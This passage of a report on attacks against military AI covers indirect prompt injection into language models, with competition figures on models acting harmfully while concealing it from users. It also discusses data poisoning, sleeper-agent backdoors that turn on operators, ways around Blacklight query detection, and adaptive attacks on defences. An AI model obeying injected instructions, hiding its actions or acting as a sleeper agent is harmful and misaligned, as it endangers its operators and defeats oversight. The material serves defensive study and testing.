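A decision-support system gives an enemy many more places to put false material. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes one that combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts from people living nearby. The system produces a ranked list of targets, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each. Language models increasingly do part of this work. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through the Maven Smart System in the campaign against Iran.

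In **indirect prompt injection**, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for its user. A language model receives both the user's request and the documents as text, so it may follow an instruction in a document as if the user had given it. For example, a captured file might contain an instruction to leave a certain site out of the summary.

A **planted false report** contains no instructions. The model may summarise it perfectly, and the summary will be wrong because the report is.

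An attacker needs different knowledge to inject instructions or plant false reports than to perturb an image. A perturbation exploits the exact numbers inside a model and often fails against a different one. Injected instructions are ordinary language, so an attacker can write them without computing anything, and a person who opened the document could often spot them. A false report doesn't depend on the model at all and could fool a human analyst just as well. Checking where reports came from will help against false ones, but retraining the model won't help much.

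A false report can mislead software more if it is repeated and the software counts each repetition as separate evidence. Suppose analysts see a 10 per cent chance that a warehouse holds missiles, and a report of missiles is five times as likely if they are there as if the warehouse has none. One report raises the chance to 36 per cent, and three independent reports raise it to 93 per cent. If an enemy plants one story and three outlets repeat it, software that counts them separately will show 93 per cent when the evidence supports at most 36.

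### How often do injected instructions work?

The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition to test this, together with AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. The scenarios came from civilian work such as email, shopping, healthcare and programming. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took the harmful action and its final answer to the user gave no sign of it.

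About 3 per cent of attack attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. An enemy would rarely have either advantage. But the rates are per attempt, and an enemy can plant more than one document. If attempts were independent and each had a 0.5 per cent chance of success, 100 of them would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one success. The competition also left out attacks that unfold over several exchanges.

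*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, found higher rates. Across the models it tested, a language model acting as judge rated 19.6 per cent of attacked runs as compromised, while a simpler automatic check gave 15.4 per cent. The two studies used different tasks and models, some of them old, so the higher rates don't mean that models have become weaker.

Attacks also made the models worse at completing their assigned tasks. The judge's score for GPT-4o-mini on this measure fell from 77.5 to 62.6 per cent. That drop might be enough for an enemy who only wanted analysts to stop trusting their software.

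Nobody has published comparable figures for a military system. ekr (2026), in a working draft on AI security policy, writes that nobody yet knows how to eliminate the risk from attackers who can supply a model's input. An army can reduce this risk by limiting what the model reads, but a system that reads no enemy messages or local social media would be much less useful for intelligence.

### Corruption as a strategy

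Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, argue that the growing use of AI to analyse large amounts of data makes corrupting that data a possible military strategy. The strategy has many possible targets, on every side. Bresnick and Probasco point out that the United States, Russia, China and Israel are all adopting decision-support systems, and that Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find American bases.

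Data poisoning appeals to attackers partly because the victim may never see the manipulation. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), written for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, contrasts poisoning with propaganda, which works only if people read or watch it. Poisoned data reaches people later, through the answers of an AI system they trust.

In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, proposes that the United States corrupt the data behind Chinese or Russian reconnaissance and targeting systems before any war starts. American law would treat this as covert action, which requires a decision by the president and notice to Congress. Conti expects that the enemy's AI would make more mistakes and that enemy commanders would lose confidence in it.

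The first difficulty in poisoning an enemy's data is getting access to it. Conti says the surest method would be a compromised engineer on the enemy's side, but that this would also be the hardest and riskiest. Although Conti describes poisoning as cheap, recruiting such a person isn't. The enemy can also check where its data came from and look for anomalies, and Conti says China and Russia are working on such countermeasures.

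The attacker would also struggle to find out whether the poisoning had worked. A backdoor has no effect until the trigger appears, so the first real test might come in battle, with a crew relying on a mark on their vehicle's roof. If the defender had retrained the model on clean data by then, the mark might do nothing.

The strongest objection to poisoning an enemy's data is the side effects. A detector corrupted to mislabel American tanks might also mislabel buses, and Conti accepts that the enemy could blame the United States for civilian deaths. He suggests triggers that work only in narrowly defined military situations. But the Lieber Institute's *Poisoned Wells Before The War* warns that armies and civilians reuse and share the same datasets, so corrupted data can spread to infrastructure and humanitarian systems that nobody meant to attack. It could also end up in American systems,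 because by Conti's own account the United States relies heavily on open, commercial and foreign data.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways worry that defenders face poisoned training data, false sensor readings, and "sleeper agents", which are models that behave well in tests but act against their operators when a certain condition arises, for example by targeting allied forces. They also point out that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, doesn't cover decision-support systems, because a person still authorises each strike.

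The memo says researchers have observed these failures in experiments, and it cites research suggesting that sleeper agents can survive safety measures, but Souly and colleagues call the evidence on this inconclusive. An attacker would also have to get the behaviour into the right model and choose a trigger that occurs in war but never in testing. Planting false reports is much easier and may be nearly as effective against a system that combines many sources.

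### Are commercial models a way in?

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that armed forces may need to keep commercial foundation models out of their systems. These are large general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, that others adapt to their own tasks. Companies train them on text and images from the open web, where an enemy can publish. They also pay large numbers of people to label data and rate answers, and some of those people could plant faults. Because nobody can trace all this data and labour, Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that commercial models can't meet the usual security requirements for military equipment.

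Some officials have agreed. Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense* quotes Jane Rathbun, the US Navy's chief information officer, as saying that such models are "not recommended for operational use cases". The use of Claude against Iran shows that the US military as a whole adopted them for operations anyway.

The finding about 250 documents, published a year later, strengthens the argument. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) also strengthens it by pointing out that an enemy can study the public models behind the Pentagon's systems without breaking into those systems. An attacker can't query a detector on a closed network, but can repeatedly test injected instructions on a commercial chatbot. Those tests would be less reliable if the military version had extra training or stricter filters.

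Other parts of the argument are weaker, including Khlaaf and colleagues' claim that it is always possible to construct attacks that transfer across all existing foundation models. In the 2026 competition, some strategies worked on several families of models, but the organisers collected 95 attacks that succeeded against the open model Qwen but none of the closed ones. An enemy who poisons the web also can't control which company's model will take in the documents, or whether that company's filters will remove them first.

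Building a separate military model would help less than it might seem. If the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, a smaller model trained on less data is no safer against the same 250 documents. The benefit would come from knowing who supplied the data. A secret model would also have far fewer users who might notice a fault. Khlaaf and colleagues concede that a separate model would still make errors and that an enemy who saw its outputs could extract information from it.

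An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) proposes the simpler rule of not trusting a model where accuracy matters unless someone can verify its training data. Applied strictly, this rule would probably exclude most commercial models now on offer.

### What has happened in real conflicts?

The clearest military precedent comes from the Vietnam War, when the US Air Force dropped sensors into the jungles of Laos and used computers to process their signals in order to attack North Vietnamese supply routes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the project as at best mildly successful and "easily spoofed by the enemy on the ground". The North Vietnamese could corrupt the data through the sensors, without access to the computers.

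Material planted during Russia's war against Ukraine has reached users of civilian chatbots. CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, reports that when the company NewsGuard audited ten leading chatbots, they repeated false claims from Kremlin-backed operations about a third of the time. The chatbots may have learned some of these claims in training and found others online while answering. However, a public chatbot is a much easier target than a system that reads classified reports.

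The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* describes Russian operations that set up imitations of Wikipedia and fake think tanks, and warns that AI systems may later take in what these sites publish. The effect on future models is a prediction, and the article does not show that the sites have misled a military system.

The public evidence that an enemy could poison target recognition, plant backdoors in fielded models or inject instructions into military software still consists of experiments and argument. In March 2025, before the campaign against Iran, DARPA said that nobody had practically demonstrated adversarial attacks on AI in operational settings. If a force has discovered a poisoned model since then, both the force and the attacker would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

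## Which defences hold up, and what do they cost?

Adversarial training has the best record against attackers who know about the defence, but it makes a model less accurate on ordinary images and protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. Some other defences are mathematically proven to work, but so far only against very small changes or patches of limited size. Patch detectors work well on familiar patterns but less predictably on new ones.

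### Adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks a model while it is still learning and teaches it the right answers to the altered images. Mądry and colleagues gave it its usual form, a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part is the attack, which searches for the allowed perturbation $\delta$ that most raises the loss $L$ for each image $x$ with correct label $y$. The outer part is the training, which adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower that worst-case loss, averaged over the data $D$. In practice, the program perturbs a batch of images with a few steps of PGD, updates the model on the perturbed images, and repeats this against the updated model with the next batch. With ten attack steps, each update takes about eleven times as many gradient calculations as in ordinary training.

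A made-up example shows why adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Suppose a truck's outline gives the right label for 90 per cent of images, and no allowed perturbation can disguise it. Thousands of faint texture cues together give the right label for 98 per cent, but an attacker can reverse them all. With ordinary training, the model relies on the textures, so it scores 98 per cent on unaltered images but close to zero under attack. Adversarial training makes it rely on the outline instead, so it scores 90 per cent with or without an attack.

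Papers on defences rarely report this cost, because they compare robust models with each other. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 of them with ordinary models. The robust models came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that measures accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. This table shows the leading robust model on three collections of photographs (CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes):

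| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to a pixel, in steps out of 255 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Most robust model, under attack (%) | 75.3 | 44.8 | 62.1 |
| Same model, ordinary images (%) | 93.6 | 75.1 | 78.8 |
| Best ordinary model, ordinary images (%) | 99.5 | 96.1 | 91.0 |
| Average cost across all robust models, same or similar architecture (points) | 7.6 | 17.5 | 8.5 |

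The last row is the fairest measure of the accuracy loss, because the best ordinary models often also have better architectures. It is still approximate, since about half of the comparisons used a related architecture rather than the same one. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the table may understate what is possible now.

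Whether a robust model is worth its lower accuracy on normal inputs depends on how often an enemy attacks. Suppose an army must choose between the two ImageNet models in the table, and the ordinary one gets every adversarial input wrong. The robust model then makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 16 per cent of inputs are adversarial. This calculation treats all mistakes as equal, but an enemy would use adversarial inputs where mistakes do the most damage.

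Training against a single-step attack takes much less computation but can fail badly. *SORA* (2026) describes one such method, which reached 57.3 per cent accuracy on ordinary images and 18.6 per cent under AutoAttack on a 100-class version of ImageNet, with a limit of 8 steps. An earlier single-step method scored 49.4 and 15.5 per cent. On a collection of medical images, the earlier method got 74.9 per cent of ordinary images right but only 1.9 per cent under attack, where the new method got 35.5 per cent. A developer who checked only ordinary accuracy would have missed the failure.

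*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) counts adversarial training among the few defences that have withstood attacks designed against them, but notes that it scales poorly to large models and does not protect against other kinds of attack. The hardened Android malware detectors described earlier were also weak against code additions left out of their training. A model trained against faint changes to every pixel gains little protection against a patch that replaces a tenth of the image.

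### Randomised smoothing and its certificate

A *certified defence* comes with a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit can change the model's label. Randomised smoothing is the best-known method. The program makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common label. If the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies get the winning label, then no perturbation with an $L_2$ length below

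$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes about 1.28.

In the three-pixel example from the first section, the image (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) has a score of 0.2. With noise of 0.1 per pixel, the classifier labels about 74.8 per cent of the noisy copies "vehicle". $\Phi^{-1}(0.748)$ is about 0.67, so the certified radius is 0.1 × 0.67 = 0.067, which is exactly the shortest distance to the decision boundary. The change of 0.05 to all three pixels that flipped the label had a length of 0.087, so it was outside this radius.

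The certificate is useful for a deep network because nobody knows the exact distance to the boundary, but it covers only very small perturbations. If $\sigma$ is 0.25 and 90 per cent of noisy copies agree, the radius is 0.32. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image, changes each value by about a fifth of one brightness step. Turning a single pixel from black to white takes a length of 1.73, so the certificate does not cover even that, let alone a sticker. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* also notes that certified radii are typically smaller than perturbations people cannot see.

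More noise can give a larger radius, but it also makes the images harder to classify. The certificate guarantees only that the label will stay the same, not that it is correct. Because the program estimates $p$ from a sample, even this guarantee holds only with high probability. Sampling also takes time. At 5 milliseconds a copy, 1,000 copies take 5 seconds, during which a drone flying at 30 metres a second covers 150 metres.

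### Certificates against patches

A patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount, so a certificate against patches has to assume a limit on their size. One method classifies many parts of the image separately and takes the most common label. Suppose an image is 100 columns wide, and a classifier labels each of its 100 bands of 10 neighbouring columns. (Bands that reach the right edge continue from the left.) A patch 8 columns wide can touch at most 17 of these bands. If 70 bands are labelled "truck" and 30 "background", the worst patch can change the count to 53 to 47, so the result is still "truck" wherever the patch is.

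A patch 12 columns wide can touch 21 bands and change the result to 49 to 51, so the certificate no longer holds. Two 8-column patches in different places can touch up to 34 bands. An enemy can therefore avoid the guarantee by printing a wider patch or using two.

Object detectors need a more elaborate version of this defence, because they have to find objects as well as label them. A defence called ObjectSeeker hides different parts of the image in turn, so that at least one view excludes the patch. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested it on photographs of pedestrians. One strong patch cut the YOLOv3 detector's average precision to 32 per cent. ObjectSeeker raised it to 69 per cent, and another certified defence, DetectorGuard, raised it to 68.5 per cent.

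Three defences without a certificate did better against the same patch, scoring about 87 per cent. A buyer therefore has to choose between a higher score against known patches and a guarantee against unknown ones of limited size and number. ObjectSeeker also needs much more computation as the number of patches grows, and Zheng and colleagues report no results for either certified defence against three patches.

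### Finding the patch

A patch that fools a detector is usually conspicuous, so a defender can train a second detector to find it. Adam Van Etten tested this defence at In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies. For *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022), he pasted ten patches published by Thys et al. and Adhikari et al. onto 1,667 satellite images. He varied their size and position at random, according to his blog post on the experiment, *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*. A detector trained on these images found the patches in 1,029 test images with an F1 score of 0.999 out of 1.

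The test used the same ten patches as the training, so this near-perfect score says nothing about new ones. Van Etten's second experiment does. He designed 24 patches to hide cars, vans, trucks and buses in drone photographs, trained a patch detector on ten of them, and tested it on all 24:

| Patches | F1 for finding the patch |
|---|---|
| Ten used in training, average | 0.75 |
| Twelve of the unseen patches, average | 0.73 |
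| Unseen grey patch, no. 23 | 0.13 |
| Unseen grey patch, no. 24 | 0.12 |

Most unseen patches were about as easy to detect as the training patches, and easier than vehicles without any patch, for which the average F1 was 0.55. But the detector missed nearly all instances of two patches. One of them, no. 23, was also the best of the 24 at hiding vehicles, cutting their F1 to 0.25, and an enemy needs only one such patch. Van Etten suggests that the detector missed these two because they were black and white while the training patches were in colour. That may not be the whole reason, since two of the training patches also have "gray" in their names.

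Once software can find a patch, the patch gives the vehicle away, as with the zebra stripes.

Most patch defences erase or smooth the suspicious area before the image reaches the detector. Zheng and colleagues tested nine such defences against 94 types of patch on eleven detectors. Without a defence, average precision on people was 31 per cent. The best defence, NutNet, which detects areas unlike those in clean images, raised it to 77 per cent and was among the fastest. PAD, which uses a large model to divide images into objects, reached 76 per cent but took about 30 seconds per image. A drone travelling at 30 metres a second would cover its last 500 metres in about 17 seconds.

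Patches that resemble natural images, such as pictures of dogs, were harder to remove. NAPGuard, a defence with its own patch detector, raised average precision by 43 points against one conspicuous patch but by only 8 against a natural-looking one. However, the natural-looking patch had done much less harm, as average precision was still 73 per cent with no defence.

More varied training data helped some defences much more than others. Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on their own collection and tested them on two types of patch that the collection did not include. Against one of these types, average precision rose from 4 to 71 per cent with a defence called SAC, but only from 18 to 22 per cent with another, Ad-YOLO.

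False alarms are the main drawback of running these defences. A defence that checks 30 frames a second and wrongly reacts to one in 1,000 does so 108 times an hour, and each time it may erase a real object. When Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches with a phone from 3 to 9 metres away, PAD did worse than many of the defences it had beaten in digital tests, because it often mistook people for patches and removed them.

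### Limits on queries and answers

PSO and other black-box searches need many answers from the target, so the target's owner can hinder them by giving fewer or less informative answers. AdversarialPSO needed 1,224 queries for a small photograph. A cap of 100 queries a day per account would stretch those over almost two weeks, but an attacker with twenty accounts would get through them in one day.

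Rounding the confidence scores is a milder measure than hiding them. If a service rounds to the nearest tenth and a particle lowers the model's confidence from 0.92 to 0.87, the service returns 0.9 both times. The swarm gets no signal that it is moving the right way until the confidence falls below 0.85. This would slow AdversarialPSO but not stop it, because the program takes larger steps when it stops making progress. Returning only a label removes the signal entirely, although other attacks can work with labels alone.

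Analysts often need the scores to decide which detections to check first. An owner can show the scores only to analysts, but that does not help if the enemy can access the analysts' screens.

A more ambitious defence tries to detect the attacker's search. The copies in a swarm all resemble one original image, and ordinary users rarely send hundreds of near-copies. Blacklight reduces each query to a set of short fingerprints and raises an alarm when too many match those of earlier queries. It compares queries from all accounts, so splitting them between accounts does not help the attacker. Another method looks for queries close to the decision boundary, where AdversarialPSO concentrates its queries in its final stage.

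*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) tested Blacklight against several attacks that use only labels. Blacklight detected 95 to 100 per cent of the older ones, but missed a version of the paper's own attack that randomised its queries so that their fingerprints no longer matched. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) also describes getting past Blacklight with a modified attack. A swarm could presumably randomise its queries in a similar way, but would need more of them.

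The same paper warns that these systems may raise false alarms over harmless images that look alike, such as stills from a security camera. This is a serious problem for military use because drone video consists almost entirely of similar images. An enemy could feed thousands of near-identical frames to a captured guidance module, but a defence that refused to process them would also refuse the similar frames it receives in flight. Query limits therefore suit online services better than detectors on drones, and they do nothing against patterns an attacker has prepared on a surrogate model.

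### When the attacker knows the defence

Most published defences appeared to work until someone designed an attack specifically against them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an *adaptive attack* as one built after the defence is complete, by an attacker who knows how the defence works. It also recommends scoring a defence by the best attack on each image. If one attack fools a model on the first five of ten images and a second fools it on the other five, the model's accuracy is 50 per cent against either attack alone but zero against an attacker who can use both.

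Many early defences failed because they only hid the gradient. Suppose the three-pixel classifier first rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to a pixel now usually has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero and FGSM fails. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient as if there were no rounding. Changing each pixel of (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) by 0.06 in the direction this gradient gives produces (0.54, 0.46, 0.44), which rounds to (0.5, 0.5, 0.4). The score is then −0.3, so the label flips. The defence raised the change needed in each pixel only from 0.04 to just over 0.05.

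Seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 relied on hidden gradients, and adaptive attacks got past them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen more in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, even though the defences' developers had tried to test against adaptive attacks. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) did the same to twelve defences for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*, although most were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks.

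Patch defences do somewhat better. Zheng and colleagues found that SAC was easy to bypass. A defence that smooths areas of sharp contrast also failed once the attacker made the patch smooth. PAD held up. So did Jedi and Zmask, because they react to features that a patch needs to work, so an attacker who removes those features weakens the patch. But Jedi and Zmask were mediocre to begin with, at 59 and 57 per cent average precision.

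Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's result partly to the difficulty of optimising gradients through such a large model. That makes the result less reassuring, because the defences of 2018 looked strong for a similar reason. An evolutionary search needs no gradient, so it would be a sensible next test of PAD, even at 30 seconds per query.

Language models can now automate some adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues had concluded was impossible because each defence requires its own analysis. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) had language models try to break published defences unaided, and the best model broke 21 per cent of the real-world defences. That was in March 2025, and current models would probably do far better. Defences that have survived only because nobody has spent a month studying them may soon be broken.

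### What GARD left behind

The largest public military effort on these problems was DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). Presenting the programme, DARPA (2019) criticised existing defences for protecting only against specific attacks chosen in advance. According to DARPA's *GARD* page, the programme aimed to develop a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences against broad categories of attack, and tests built around realistic scenarios. The researchers came from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google.

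They released four resources to the public:

- **Armory** is a testbed that runs attacks against a defended model in repeatable scenarios.
- **The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)** is a library of attacks and defences. It began outside GARD, as DARPA (2021) acknowledges, and the programme developed it further.
- **APRICOT** is a set of about 1,000 photographs of printed patches in real surroundings.
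- **Google's self-study material** contains deliberately simple defences on which researchers can practise their attacks.

GARD's findings are harder to establish than the tools it produced. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, said GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both patches and noise patterns, but he gave no figures. According to the programme's budget papers, existing defences were brittle because work had focused on individual attacks and testing was weak. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, when the work was ending.

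Some of the programme's tools remained in use after it ended. DARPA passed some to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), and the office's slides, *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), list ART and Armory among its testing tools. CDAO also runs the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), which supplies testing software to military programmes, laboratories, companies and universities, according to CDAO's *Analytic Tools*. JATIC helped pay for Armory's successor, Two Six Technologies' *Armory-library*. It also includes IBM's *Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART)*, a selection of ART's methods for military testers, which *Introduction to HEART* describes as ready for operational use.

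These descriptions name the tools' intended users but do not list any weapons or sensors that anyone has tested with them. In November 2026 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that the office's programmes are to continue but its website now gives much less information about who runs them.

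DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide to research the agency wants from universities, calls static defences insufficient against opponents who probe a system and adapt. It also lists credible measurement of robustness as an open problem, seven years after DARPA's GARD programme set out to improve such measurement.

### From the benchmark to the field

The robust-accuracy figures above are for attacks that change any pixel of a small or ordinary photograph by at most 4 or 8 brightness steps. The Dutch attack on military video described earlier was similar, changing each frame by up to 8 steps, so adversarial training is a natural defence for a camera feed that an intruder might alter. The figures are a poor guide to how a detector would handle a painted roof or a set of radar reflectors, because the enemy faces no such limit there.

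Patch benchmarks come closer, but the best one uses pedestrians, and its physical test stopped at 9 metres. The patches grew weaker with distance in that test, with average precision rising from about 60 to 85 per cent as the camera moved away. A defence may therefore look good at long range partly because the patch has already stopped working. The ranking of defences also changed between the digital and printed tests, with PAD falling in the printed one.

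DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) notes that most evidence for the attacks also comes from laboratories. A fielded detector might therefore be safer than its robust accuracy suggests, if the enemy cannot deliver the worst-case input, or less safe, if the enemy uses a kind of input that was not in the training. The loss of ordinary accuracy is more certain. If a vehicle detector lost the 8.5 percentage points that ImageNet models lost on average, it would make 85 more mistakes per 1,000 vehicles, even if no enemy ever attacked it.

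## How is a military AI system tested against an adversary?

A sound test has six steps. Testers describe the attacker, decide how to measure the mission's success, and record how the system performs without an attack and with random changes. They then attack it with several methods, attack it again using knowledge of its defences, and repeat the tests in the field. Researchers have done most of this in laboratories. But Bastian, the US Army officer who runs DARPA's SABER programme, said in March 2025 that nobody was yet attacking battlefield AI this way under operational conditions.

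An *AI red team* is a group authorised to find an AI system's weaknesses by attacking it as an enemy would.

### Who is the enemy, and what counts as harm?

Testers should specify the attacker's knowledge, access, time and money. For example, the enemy may have the model's parameters, a captured drone, or only some photographs of the drone. Suppose a detector missed 80 per cent of trucks in a test where the attackers had the parameters and altered pixels in the video feed. That result is evidence of the danger from someone who breaks into the system, but it is of little use for predicting how well the detector would work against an enemy who can only paint the trucks. Testing only against attackers without inside knowledge is also a mistake, because it can make a detector look safe when an enemy who captured one could defeat it.

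In the announcement of SABER, Bastian similarly criticizes most earlier research for assuming that the attacker already has the model's parameters and fully controls each input, without addressing how an attacker would gain that access and control. The announcement treats the published success rates as an upper bound and calls it an open question whether attacks would reach it in practice.

Testers also have to choose what to measure. Detection rates for single frames are easy to collect, but they can overstate or understate an attack's effect on the whole system, which also depends on how many detections the software needs before it alerts the operator. Suppose a drone films each truck for 20 frames, and treat the frames as independent, although real frames are not. The detector finds a plain truck in 90 per cent of frames and a truck with an adversarial patch in 30 per cent. If the software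 alerts the operator after a single detection, it still reports 99.9 per cent of the patched trucks. If it waits for five detections in a row, it reports 99 per cent of the plain trucks but only 3 per cent of the patched ones.

### Baselines and enough trials

Without baselines, a tester can't tell how much of a failure the attack caused. Here are invented results for three kinds of truck:

| Truck | Missed (%) |
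|---|---|
| Plain | 8 |
| With a random pattern | 22 |
| With an optimised pattern of the same size | 40 |

The design of the optimised pattern accounts for only 18 of the 40 points in the last row. The detector misses 8 per cent of trucks anyway, and covering part of the truck adds 14 points. Without the earlier rows as baselines, all 40 points could be credited to the pattern. Such a baseline can change a study's conclusion. At West Point, random changes to network traffic records did as well on average as particle swarm optimisation.

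The team should also alternate between filming plain and patterned trucks within the same hour. If it films all the plain trucks on Monday and the patterned ones on Thursday, it can't separate the effect of the pattern from that of the weather.

Small tests provide only weak evidence. With 20 passes per truck, the standard error of the difference between the two patterns is about 14 points, so the 18-point gap could easily be chance. With 200 passes per truck, the standard error falls to about 4.5 points. Even if an attack fails 60 times out of 60, its true success rate could still be as high as 5 per cent.

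### More than one attack

Testers should score a system by the best attack on each input and include at least one search that doesn't use gradients. An attacker who knows the system's parameters can do everything an outsider can, so if a search without gradients succeeds where a gradient attack fails, the gradient attack is probably broken or the defence has merely hidden the gradient. A test that used only gradient attacks would wrongly record that defence as strong.

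The team then needs to run an adaptive attack on the finished defence, since such attacks have broken most published defences. The test report should state how long the team tried, because failing to break the defence in two days is weaker evidence of robustness than failing in two months. If the owner later retrains the model, the result applies only to the old version.

Field trials come last because they are slow and expensive, but no other test can replace them. In the Peugeot experiment described earlier, the detector that looked most vulnerable in simulation was the least vulnerable on the real car.

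Even a field trial can miss a fault designed to escape it. Bastian's SABER announcement gives the example of an intruder who poisons the training data so that a vehicle's model performs badly in one particular environment but well on test ranges. Testers would have to vary the location and check where the data came from to have a chance of finding the fault.

### Letting a search look for failures

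Testers can also use an evolutionary search, which can vary either pixels or the settings of a simulator, such as the height of the sun, the haze, the drone's altitude and the direction of the truck.

Testing every combination of six settings with ten values each would take a million runs, or more than 11 days at one second per run. A swarm of 50 particles would complete 40 rounds in 2,000 runs, which takes about 33 minutes. It may not find the worst combination, but testers can take the bad ones it finds and recreate them outdoors.

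A search of this kind can't measure how often a system will fail in service, because it targets conditions likely to cause failure. Even if 600 of the 2,000 runs fail, the failure rate in ordinary use could still be one in a thousand. To estimate that rate, testers have to draw conditions at random from those they expect in service, although random sampling is a weak way to find failures.

### Testing against the laws of physics

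*Physics-Guided Adversarial Machine Learning for Aircraft Systems Simulation* (Ben Braiek, Reid and Khomh, 2022) uses particle swarm optimization (PSO), a search method, to test two neural networks that simulate parts of civil aircraft. The data came from test flights, and the project's industrial partner was the aircraft maker Bombardier. The study doesn't involve an adversary, but it shows what a search can and can't do for a tester.

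One network predicts the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Its inputs include airspeed, weight, and the position of the flaps and slats, movable surfaces that add lift at low speed. It was trained on 1,338 stretches of steady flight. The other network predicts temperatures at the front edge of the wing, which hot air keeps free of ice. It was trained on only 90 stretches, because pilots have to hold the aircraft steady for up to tens of minutes to produce each one.

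Testers normally compare a prediction with a measurement, but nobody has measurements for flights that never took place. The researchers used rules from physics instead. An aircraft that is heavier and slower, with its flaps and slats further in, needs a larger angle of attack to stay up. The search therefore starts from a real flight $x$, changes the inputs only in those directions to get a new flight $\hat{x}$, and scores the new flight by

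$$\text{fitness}(\hat{x}) = f(x) - f(\hat{x})$$

where $f$ is the network's prediction. The score is positive when the predicted angle falls, although it should have risen. For example, the network might predict 5.0 degrees for the real flight and 4.2 degrees for the heavier, slower one. The fitness is then 0.8. If the engineers allow 0.3 degrees for noise, the new flight counts as a violation.

Other rules cover changes that should lower the output, and a third kind requires almost identical flights to get almost identical predictions. Every candidate also had to be a flight the aircraft could make, with a possible combination of speed, altitude and temperature.

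An ordinary swarm looks for one best solution. Ben Braiek and colleagues instead kept every violation that the swarm came across. They gave PSO, a genetic algorithm and random sampling the same number of candidates, about 903,000 for each network:

| | Random sampling | Genetic algorithm | PSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations, angle of attack | 3,186 | 2,161 | 25,134 |
| Violations, wing temperature | 67 | 56 | 3,885 |
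| Candidates that were possible flights, angle of attack (%) | 31 | 28 | 44 |
| Duplicates among violations, wing temperature (%) | 0 | 35 | 82 |

PSO found 8 times as many violations as random sampling on one network and 58 times as many on the other. It also produced possible flights more often, but that explains only a small part of the difference. The genetic algorithm did worse than random sampling, so evolutionary methods don't always produce better tests.

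The counts exclude exact duplicates, but two nearly identical flights still count as two violations. Since 82 per cent of the violations PSO found on the wing network were exact repeats, many of the others probably came from the same few places. Ben Braiek and colleagues suspect that the swarm relied too heavily on its earlier successes. Grouping similar failures before counting them would give testers a better estimate of how many separate faults a model has.

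The researchers then retrained the networks with a penalty for breaking the rules, using the violations from each search in turn. This is what happened to the angle-of-attack network:

| Source of the violations | Violations removed (%) | Typical error before (degrees) | Typical error after (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 81 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Genetic algorithm | 78 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
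| PSO | 85 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

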